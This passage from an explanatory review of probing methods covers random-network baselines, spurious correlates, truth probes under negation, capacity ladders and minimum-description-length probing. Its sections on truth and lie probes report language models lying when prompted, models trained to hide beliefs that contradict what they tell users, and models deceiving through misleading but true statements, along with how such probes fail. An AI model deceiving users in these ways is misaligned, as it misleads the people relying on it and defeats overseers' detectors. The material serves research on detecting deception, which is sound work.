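Even a perfect linear world model could score low if it varied in many directions, because a few concepts can explain only a few of them. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances along the representation's principal components, its main directions of variation, and let r be the number of linearly independent concepts. The reverse R² can't exceed the ceiling

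C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

The example has a ceiling of 0.9, so the concept takes only 0.11 of the share it could have.

Spectral concentration measures whether the concepts lie along the largest principal components. It gives each of the top r components equal weight, however much variance it carries:

SC = (1/r) Σ R²(z → component i), summed over i = 1, …, r

SC is 0 in the example because the largest component is the unrelated activation. Swapping the two variances would raise the reverse R² to 0.9 and SC to 1 without changing the forward R².

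The last measurement is transfer. The experimenter fits probe weights w_A under one condition, such as one style of drawing, then computes the correlation between w_A·f(x) and z(x) on inputs from another condition. A linear world model should score close to the maximum on all three.

### A simulation with known concepts

Kutluozen and colleagues first used data whose concepts they knew exactly, the two coordinates of a random point in a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions turned each point into an input for a two-layer network, which produced between 4 and 1,024 activations. The researchers left some networks with random weights and trained others to predict the coordinates through a linear output layer, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

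The random networks' forward R² was close to 1 by about 100 activations. For the transfer test, probes were trained on points near the centre of the square and used to predict points further out. The results for 1,024 activations are below.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, weight decay | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
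| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | about 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Weight decay caused the difference between the two trained networks. An output layer needs large weights to read a concept from a direction with little variance. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it pushes the concepts into the directions with the most variance. Training on the concepts was not enough by itself to produce a linear world model, even though both networks could output the coordinates perfectly.

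The measurements worked less well on the random network. Its reverse R² levelled off at about 0.2, although in theory it should fall towards zero. The coordinates already explain about 0.25 of the variance of the cosine inputs, so the random layers may have passed some of this on. A value of 0.2 also isn't low relative to its ceiling. Spectral concentration clearly separated narrow random networks from narrow trained ones, but in random networks it rose from 0.16 at 4 activations to 0.71 at 1,024. In the widest networks, only the raw reverse R² differed greatly between random and trained networks.

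### Trained and random vision networks

To test real networks, the same researchers drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld. Every scene contains four people and two animals. The probes had to predict the figures' twelve position coordinates from 768 activations of DINOv3-B/16, an image network trained on unlabelled pictures.

The forward R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Much of this gap came from the ridge penalty. The random network's activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the same penalty constrained its probe far more. Tuning the penalty separately for each network raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.66, which cut the gap by more than half. With the fixed penalty, the random network's probe was especially poor at locating the small animals, with an R² of 0.17 compared with 0.41 for the people.

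The reverse R² differed by a larger factor, 0.18 against 0.02, and hardly depended on the penalty. To test transfer between styles, the researchers averaged the network's activations over the whole image. When probes trained on one style were applied to the other, their predictions had a correlation with the true positions of 0.65 for the trained network and 0.23 for the random network. Within one style, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.51.

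All six transformers in the study had a higher reverse R² than their random versions. But in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, random weights did almost as well as trained weights on transfer (0.31 against 0.34). In ResNet-50, random weights did better than trained weights on both forward R² (0.95 against 0.93) and transfer (0.46 against 0.27). The researchers left ResNet-50 out of their counts because the normalisation layers in its random version had never adjusted to any data.

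DINOv3's results look less impressive next to those for raw pixels. A linear probe on the images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995. The pixels' reverse R² was 0.17, close to DINOv3's, and their share of the ceiling was 0.42, higher than DINOv3's 0.31. Training therefore preserved information that random layers made harder to read, but a network could get either score without computing anything about positions.

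Other image collections gave mixed results. In the next table, the first number in each pair is for trained DINOv3 and the second is for random weights. CelebA contains face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The last three collections are standard benchmarks with simple scenes.

| Images | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World (both drawing styles) | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
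| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

The CelebA probes used a fixed penalty, so the random network's forward score on that dataset may be too low. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, random weights have a much higher reverse R² than trained weights. When a picture shows one object on a plain background, the object's position, size and colour cause most of the variation in the pixels. They also cause most of the variation in a random network's representation if it stays close to the input. On 3D Shapes, raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84.

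The way labels are encoded can even change which network scores higher. DINOv3's reverse R² on 3D Shapes was 0.56 below the random network's when hue was encoded as an angle on a circle, but 0.08 above it when every concept was encoded as a plain number. The difference changed sign for two of the six pairs of transformer and benchmark, so Kutluozen and colleagues warn against using reverse predictivity to rank networks.

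Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen concepts, but not other ways of encoding them. A concept that lies on a curve, such as the circle of weekdays, scores low even if the network encodes it faithfully. A concept also scores low if it is rarely active, has little variance or shares its dimensions with others in superposition. All of these problems probably affect language models too, though the researchers have not yet tested any. A language model may represent thousands of concepts in the same space, so few of them can account for much of the variance.

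### Untrained baselines for language

Researchers had found years earlier that probes can score highly on language networks with random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, with untrained ones. Part-of-speech probes were about 93.8 per cent accurate on an untrained network and about 96 per cent accurate on a trained language model. Always choosing a word's most frequent tag gave 89.9 per cent. When the probes were trained on only a tenth of the labels, accuracy fell to about 90.5 per cent on the untrained network but stayed above 95 per cent on the language model.

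Random recurrent layers mix the vectors of neighbouring words without destroying them, so a probe trained on many labelled examples can learn which combinations of words go with which tags. With fewer examples, the probe benefits more from a network that has already grouped similar words together. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* also compares trained ELMo with a version in which random matrices replace all the layers above the word vectors. The number of bits needed to transmit the labels, which is higher when a probe needs more examples, separated the two versions much more clearly than accuracy did.

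Random networks owe some of their abilities to their architecture. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reported that an untrained recurrent network given trained word vectors scored well on many probing tasks. Repeated multiplication by the same random matrix marks each word's position. But the network also did well at detecting sentences with one word replaced, where position should not help. For example, it correctly flagged "I didn't come here to reunite you", in which "reunite" had replaced "undermine", although human judges had accepted the sentence. The researchers suspected that the architecture had other useful biases.

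In *No Training Required* (2019), random recurrent networks did well on several tasks that depend on word order, while a random projection of word vectors without recurrence often did no better than always choosing the most common answer. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on random transformers, by contrast, relied mostly on which words were present and hardly at all on their order. These probes did better than always choosing the most common answer, but far worse than probes on trained models.

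### Testing against many random networks

A second random network might score higher than the first, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the permutation formula for p-values with many random networks in place of shuffled labels. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed a dead salmon apparently responding to photographs of people.

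The paper applied this test to BERT. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers can fail even if they contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already linearly decodable from the word vectors and survives the random layers.

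The same paper used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the transformer layers. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training those layers had helped. But even the word vectors' R² of about 0.45 would have looked like impressive knowledge of geography if compared only with guessing.

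### Interpretable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels, can also give convincing results on random networks. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with noise of the same mean and variance. Some of these copies kept the trained word vectors.

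To score a feature, one language model describes the texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts are the right ones. The scores for trained and random transformers were often similar, especially in the larger models. In a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. The random transformers evidently got their scores because each word always has the same vector.

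Their features were also simpler. Many responded to a single word or word fragment, such as "Christian" or "tasks", at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and one in the 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to phrases about economic development. The average scores did not show this difference because a single-word feature is easy to describe.

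Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve the superposition already present in language. If an input is a weighted sum of concept directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, the same concepts summed along new directions. Linear probes can also work after this multiplication, because a square random matrix is almost certainly invertible, so any concept that was linearly decodable before it remains so after. Heap and colleagues stress that sparse autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones, and that only the averages fail to show the difference.

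Random networks fail some tests. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for concepts in small sets of individual activations. Three language models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 with trained weights and between 0.60 and 0.68 with random weights. Two of the random models reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 for none of the 175 concepts, and the third reached it for 11. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between word vectors that random projection preserves.

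### Random networks and pure noise

Unlike a random network, whose output still depends on its input, a null encoder outputs noise unrelated to the input. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) used one in *Who Guards the Guardians?* to test measures of identifiability, which researchers use to judge whether a representation has recovered the variables behind the data.

The most common of these, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each concept with the activation that matches it best and averages the correlations. Pure noise scored as high as 0.83 when there were half as many activations as examples. With enough activations to choose from, one will match any concept by luck. For m activations and n examples, the expected score is at least about

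√(2 log m / n)

For 4,096 activations, the formula gives 0.41 with 100 examples and 0.18 with 500. Joshi and colleagues advise against using the measure when the number of activations, m, is more than a tenth of the number of examples, n. This ratio is a rough guide, since with 4,096 activations and 8,192 examples, m is half of n, yet the formula gives only 0.05. Running the measure on noise with the same m and n as the real experiment is safer than relying on the ratio.

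Joshi and colleagues computed the R² of a linear probe on held-out examples, so it stayed near zero on noise. A probe that scores well on a random network has therefore usually found real information about the input, though training did not put it there.

### What the baseline controls for

A random-initialisation baseline trains the same probe on the same inputs, but uses activations from a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the trained network scores clearly higher, the difference must come from its learned weights. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses this baseline to separate information that is merely decodable from information that is "emergent", which a probe must recover better from the trained model than from the random one. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead measure how much the probe can memorise.

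What the difference means depends on which weights are random.

| Random part | What the trained network's lead measures |
|---|---|
| All weights | Everything learned in training, including word vectors |
| All layers, with trained word vectors kept | What the trained layers add to the word vectors |
| One layer or block | What that part contributes, given the rest |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible baseline. These are useless for an ordinary linear probe, even one with an L2 penalty, because the probe can rotate its weights in the same way and get the same score as on the original activations.

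A random network can be too weak a baseline, because its deep layers may scramble information that the input held in a simple form, as they did with place names and the positions in SVG-World. A trained network that avoids this damage will then look as if it had learned the concept. Probing the word vectors or pixels directly guards against this mistake. The penalty also needs to be tuned separately for each network, and the random weights should have a realistic scale.

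Comparing against a random network can also mislead when a concept is easy to read from the input, because the random network may match the trained one even though the trained one relies on the concept for its output. A tie shows that the probe found no contribution from training, but the trained network may still represent and use the concept.

A large gap between the trained and random networks' scores also doesn't show what the trained network learned. Training may have produced the concept, another concept correlated with it, or generally better features that a probe can combine to recover many concepts. Any of these would raise the trained network's score above the random network's.

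## How can a weak probe create structure that is not there?

A linear probe that cannot express a concept may still score well by using another feature that often occurs with the concept. The experimenter then labels a direction with the concept's name when it encodes something else.

In the film review example, the writer liked the film when x₁ (sincere or sarcastic) matches x₂ (kind or unkind). Suppose the network also stores the review's length in a third activation, x₃ (1 for long, −1 for short). In the training data, 80 per cent of the writers who liked the film wrote long reviews, and 80 per cent of the others wrote short ones. Length is otherwise unrelated to sincerity and kindness.

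With enough data, a logistic probe gives x₁ and x₂ weights of zero, because neither is related to opinion or length by itself. It gives x₃ a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39, so every long review gets a probability of 0.8 and every short one 0.2. The probe's accuracy depends only on how often length and opinion agree in the test data.

| Agreement between length and opinion | Logistic probe | Probe that also receives x₁x₂ |
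|---|---|---|
| 80% (as in training) | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% |

Testing the probe on held-out reviews from the same source would not reveal the mistake, because length predicts opinion in those reviews too. Shuffling the labels would not reveal it either, because the correlation between length and opinion is real. The probe is even perfectly calibrated on such reviews, and its 0.28 bits of linear V-information come entirely from length.

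A probe can be accurate even if no single feature is very informative. If 21 features each agree with a concept 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 83 per cent of the time. A linear probe can compute that vote by giving all 21 the same weight. With thousands of activations as input, a probe may combine many weak correlates that an experimenter would not notice individually.

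### Unrelated features in a probe for a linear concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use unrelated features even when the concept can be linearly decoded with perfect accuracy from its own features alone.

A made-up dataset with four equally common kinds of input shows why.

| Concept present? | Concept's own activation | Unrelated activation |
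|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | 3 | −1 |
| no | −1 | −1 |
| no | −3 | 1 |

Suppose a probe reads two activations. The first is always positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent, while the second has no overall correlation with the concept. A probe that uses only the first activation classifies every training point correctly, and the nearest points are 1 away from its boundary. A probe that adds the two activations is also always right on the training data, and its nearest points are 1.41 away. Logistic regression on separable data converges to the boundary with the widest margin, so it ends up weighting both activations equally. It then misclassifies a new input at (0.5, −1), which has the concept, because the two activations sum to −0.5.

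Kumar and colleagues' condition is that the unrelated features can correctly separate the inputs closest to the boundary of the "clean" probe, which uses only the concept's features. Tilting the probe slightly towards the unrelated features then moves those inputs further from the boundary. The other inputs are far enough away that a slight tilt does not make them the closest. The proof assumes that the representation keeps the concept's features apart from the rest, which should make the clean probe easier to learn.

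To measure the problem, Kumar and colleagues look at the minority examples, those that go against the usual correlation between the concept and the other label. If A is the probe's accuracy on these examples and A* is a clean probe's accuracy on them, then

spuriousness score = |1 − A/A*|

In the film example, the minority is the long negative reviews and the short positive ones. The logistic probe gets all of these wrong, so its score is 1. The experimenter approximates a clean probe by training on data in which the other label never varies, such as long reviews only.

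These mistakes matter when researchers use probes to delete a concept. One method trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the probe's direction from the representation and repeats the process. Kumar and colleagues applied it to classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so removing the concept should have changed nothing. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever the concept and task labels were correlated in the probe's training data, repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60 per cent. Researchers could wrongly take these falls as evidence that the classifiers relied on the concept.

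### How much correlation can a probe tolerate?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied the correlation between concepts in the probes' training data. They generated about 382,000 sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then repeated some sentences so that two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occurred together more often. For each training set, they fitted a linear probe for every value on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They scored each probe by the correlation between its outputs and the true labels.

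The scores hardly changed until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.5, then fell. Even so, the probes did better than every kind of sparse autoencoder up to a correlation of 0.9. One autoencoder, trained on the differences between paired sentences, did worse than the probes over most of the range but held steady even when the concepts always occurred together.

This result is more encouraging than the film example, mainly because the concepts were linearly decodable. Training examples in which the correlate gives the wrong answer push a probe's weights towards the concept only if the probe can express it. Otherwise, the correlate remains the best available fit, however many such examples are added.

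Mueller and colleagues also found that features that separated concepts well on labels did not necessarily control them separately. They amplified the autoencoder feature that best matched each concept and measured the effect on all the concepts. For the average feature, the change in the intended concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined change in the others, depending on the model, autoencoder and training correlation. They did not run this test on the probes' directions.

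### Truth probes and the word "not"

The best-studied case of this problem is truth probes, which predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers hope to use them as lie detectors, so a probe that has learned only a correlate of truth could give false reassurance.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe on LLaMA 30b. They trained it on affirmative statements about topics such as animals and cities, then tested it on scientific facts and their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. They trained a second set of probes on more data, including the affirmative scientific facts and negated statements about companies.

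| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, second set of probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

The first probes were less accurate than random guessing on negated facts, so the pattern they had learned often gave the wrong answer there. They were MLPs with three hidden layers, so the failure did not come from restricting the probe to linear functions. In the film example, a stronger probe solved the problem because the training data included reviews where length and opinion disagreed. If two properties always agree in the training data, no probe can learn from the labels which one the experimenter meant.

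Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have worked about as well as truth on their data, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". They argue that some of these are very hard to rule out. Experimenters can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and those tend to be statements that people commonly believe and can easily check.

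Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, examined another candidate, the probability that the model gives to the text. They measured how the probability LLaMA-2-70B gives to simple statements correlates with whether those statements are true.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| "The city of [city] is in [country]" | 0.85 |
| The same, with "not" | −0.63 |
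| "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]" | 0.95 |
| The same, with "not" | −0.89 |

The sign changes because, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that detected only how closely two words are associated would be right about most affirmative statements and wrong about most negated ones.

To test whether truth probes were only detecting probable text, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a very likely or an unlikely token. These probes could tell true Spanish translations from false ones, but did worse than chance on data where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better in the larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons, both "x is larger than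 y" and "x is smaller than y", were more than 95 per cent accurate on the translations. So these models linearly encode something closer to truth than text probability is.

Training a probe on opposite statements helps because a feature such as "the first number is bigger" goes with truth in "larger than" comparisons and with falsehood in "smaller than" comparisons. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements in one set was opposite to that in the other, as if that feature dominated. In the 70B model, the direction was the same in both sets.

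### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure under negation with a formula for the representation of a statement:

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average representation of statements in the same dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

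The formula also determines when a probe trained only on affirmative statements will fail. If the probe uses the difference between the class means, its direction is t_G + t_P. For a negated statement, subtracting μ leaves τ(t_G − t_P), so the probe's score is

τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe still works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P. If t_P is longer, the probe reverses every answer, and if they are equally long, its scores carry no information.

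In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found all three situations in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33 per cent. In the middle layers, t_G explained more than t_P. As the formula predicts, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they scored the false statement higher in almost every pair of one true and one false statement. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well.

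Bürger and colleagues found t_G by training on affirmative and negated statements together. On unseen topics, their method and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture were both about 94 per cent accurate. Their method was better at telling lies from honest replies in role-played scenarios, half of which gave the model a reason to lie, such as selling a house with termites. It was right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression, but this test had only 104 clear-cut replies, all from one model.

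They also found that true and false statements about cities remained linearly separable after they removed both t_G and t_P from the training activations. Some features therefore track truth within a single topic. A probe trained on one topic can use these features, and its score would not show that it had.

Negation does not always cause problems for probes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negating statements did not change the AUROC of either linear or nonlinear probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction become more alike as models become more capable, so part of the disagreement may come from which model was tested. A general truth direction could plausibly develop because it helps a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues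 trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so the truth of the earlier text helped predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

### Counting, prompts and new sources

Test statements can differ from training statements in ways other than negation. Poulis and colleagues tried statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so their truth was linearly decodable. A probe trained on the same kind of statement with only two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city statements. The direction that separated true from false statements in the easier task barely separated them in the harder one, although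 both tasks were about where cities are.

The prompt also affected the probes. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probe directions were almost perpendicular in some layers. The question also improved transfer between some tasks. With it, probes trained on one-step sums reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on simple facts, up from 0.96 without it.

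In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found that changing the writing style left the truth direction largely intact, but negation caused real problems. Changing the corpus did more damage than changing the style or medical specialty, even when both corpora consisted of exam questions. A probe that still works after rewording may therefore depend on features specific to one collection of questions.

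### Probes for lies

A lie detector has to recognise statements that the model treats as false, which requires knowing what the model believes. Many datasets avoid this problem by instructing the model to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, trains probes on replies, counting a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. A probe could do well on such data by detecting the instruction, so the paper also tests each probe on kinds of lies left out of its training.

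Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of which were activation probes. All four detected prompted lies better in more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they told users. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only the fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison somewhat favoured the judge, because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. The probes may have done worse because they had learned to recognise the circumstances of prompted lying, which were missing in the trained models.

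Even a perfect truth probe would not detect all deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some language models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, a salesperson asked about termites might answer, "The last inspection found nothing," which is true but misleading if that inspection was ten years ago. A high score on a dataset of lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe can detect deception in general.

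### When a concept seems to emerge at a layer

When probe accuracy rises with depth, the network may only have recoded information that was already there, as in the earlier weather example. Researchers who plot accuracy against depth often conclude instead that the network computes the concept at the layers where accuracy rises.

For example, in the early layers that Poulis and colleagues probed, the strongest truth-related direction was t_P, which carries the product of τ (whether the statement is true) and p (whether it is negated). If another direction in the same layer carries p, multiplying the two gives τp × p = τ. Truth would then be an exclusive-or of two linearly decodable properties, and a probe that can multiply them would recover it several layers before a linear probe could. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the model has not yet computed the truth direction in those layers,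 but they say they cannot rule out a nonlinear encoding of truth.

The choice of statements also changes the layer at which a concept seems to emerge. On affirmative statements alone, a linear probe for truth is already nearly perfect at layer 4, so truth seems to emerge by then. If the same probe also has to work on negated statements, truth seems to emerge only in the middle of the network. Similarly, when the statements involved counting cities in a list, probe accuracy rose early for lists of two, as it did for simple facts, but late for lists of five. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model checks the two-city statements by comparing two facts, without counting. An experimenter who used only the short lists might have concluded that the model counts in its early layers.

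The best-known claim about the order of layers is Tenney, Das and Pavlick's 2019 report that BERT repeats the steps of a traditional language-processing system in the expected order: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the evidence in 2022 but found no conclusive support for this separation by layer. They found stronger patterns when they also considered token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and argued that depth alone may be a poor way to explain how BERT works.

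Shortcuts could produce part of such an order even if the network had no pipeline. A probe can guess the part of speech of most words from the word alone, even in the first layers, but it has no such easy cue for coreference.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that probe results support conclusions only about decodability. If a probe on some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, we can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer represents or computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode a different concept that influences both the activations at this layer and the refusal.

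### Why simple features can look more important

Probes and similar methods can also give a false impression of which features matter most in a network. In 2024, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute several features of the same input, some simple and some complex. The networks learned all of them equally well, but the simple features usually accounted for more of the variation in the activations, as did the features that the networks learned earlier.

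Suppose a network stores a simple feature s and a complex feature c, each equal to 1 or −1, as the representation (3s, c). It outputs both exactly by multiplying the first activation by 1/3 and the second by 1. Both features matter equally to the output, but s accounts for 90 per cent of the representation's variance.

A regularised probe shows the same bias. Ridge regression with a penalty equal to the number of examples shrinks the prediction of s to 0.9s and that of c to 0.5c. The R² is then 0.99 for s and 0.75 for c, whereas both would be 1 without the penalty.

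In a 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues showed that such biases can distort conclusions from principal component analysis, regression and comparisons between networks. Two networks may look alike because the same simple features account for most of the variance in both, even if they differ in the complex ones.

How often words occur together in the training text may have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations of relations whose words often appear together, such as country and capital, but not of rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. If this pattern is general, ranking relations by how well a linear method recovers them would partly rank them by how often their words occur together.

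## What else must be measured before a probe's score can be interpreted?

Training probes of different sizes on different amounts of data helps to show whether a low score means that the concept is missing or that the probe is too weak to recover it. To find out whether the network uses a concept that a probe recovers, an experimenter has to change the network's activations and check how its output changes.

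### Adding capacity in steps

A capacity ladder is a series of probes in which each can express everything that the previous one could, and more. The experimenter fits the linear probe first and then adds a small MLP to it:

score = w·h + b + MLP(h)

The MLP's output weights start at zero, so the larger probe starts out identical to the linear one. The experimenter then tries wider MLPs until the held-out score stops rising, and also trains each probe on shuffled targets. With shuffled targets, the held-out score should stay at chance whatever the width. If it rises, there is a flaw in the selection or scoring, such as reporting only the best of many widths. Control tasks and untrained networks test whether a large probe has computed the concept by itself, which shuffling cannot show.

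Spiridonov and colleagues built such a ladder for an October 2026 study of image networks, using a layer's own input as the target instead of a human label. A convolutional layer reads one small patch of numbers at a time, and they tested how well a probe could reconstruct each patch from the layer's output. In seven of nine networks, the linear probe's R² was close to 1 at the start of the network but only 0.1 to 0.4 at the end, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position.

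They then tried MLPs up to 16 times as wide as the layer's output in 60 cases, made up of 20 layers, each with trained weights, random weights and weights trained for reconstruction. They had decided in advance that widening the MLP from 4 to 16 times the output's width should change R² by less than 0.01 in at least 80 per cent of cases, and that the score on shuffled targets should stay below 0.1 in at least 90 per cent. The actual figures were only 63 and 58 per cent.

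The wider MLPs kept improving mainly in layers that had to compress their input into fewer dimensions, so the scores there are lower bounds on what a larger probe could recover. The shuffled-target scores, which averaged 0.124 for the widest MLPs, are harder to explain, because memorising shuffled targets should not help on held-out patches. The cause may be the baseline. If R² compares the error with a single mean for all the numbers in a patch, a probe can score above zero just by predicting each number's own average.

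The comparison between trained and random weights was more stable. In 18 of 20 layers, switching from the linear probe to the widest MLP did not change which weights the probe recovered more from. The switch typically changed the size of the difference by 0.010, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret.

They also tested the probes on tiny black-and-white patches, for which they could calculate exactly how much information a layer kept. When they compared a layer trained for classification with a random one, the linear probe scored higher on the more informative layer in only 68 per cent of pairs. An MLP did so in 77 per cent and the best possible decoder in 90 per cent. So comparing two representations with only a linear probe can easily give the wrong answer about which is more informative.

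### How many examples does the probe need?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more labels to do so. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by treating probing as a problem of sending messages. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, sending a label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. But Bob has no probe, and sending him one would also take bits.

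The "online code" gets around this. Alice sends a first block of labels without any help. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses hers to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and blocks that end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on up to n, the total is

code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first tᵢ labels gives to the next block.

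As a made-up example, take 800 texts, half of them in French, and two layers of a network.

| Labels in block | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total bits | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no probe yet) | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All 800 | | 290 | | 390 |

By the last block the two probes are equally good, so an ordinary comparison would show no difference between the layers. Layer B's code is 100 bits longer because its probe needed more examples to become as good. Without any probe, encoding the labels would take 800 bits. Suppose a probe trained on all the labels could encode them in 120 bits. Voita and Titov would attribute the remaining 170 bits of layer A's code and 270 bits of layer B's to the probe itself.

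They applied the method to ELMo with an MLP probe, using real part-of-speech tags and the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

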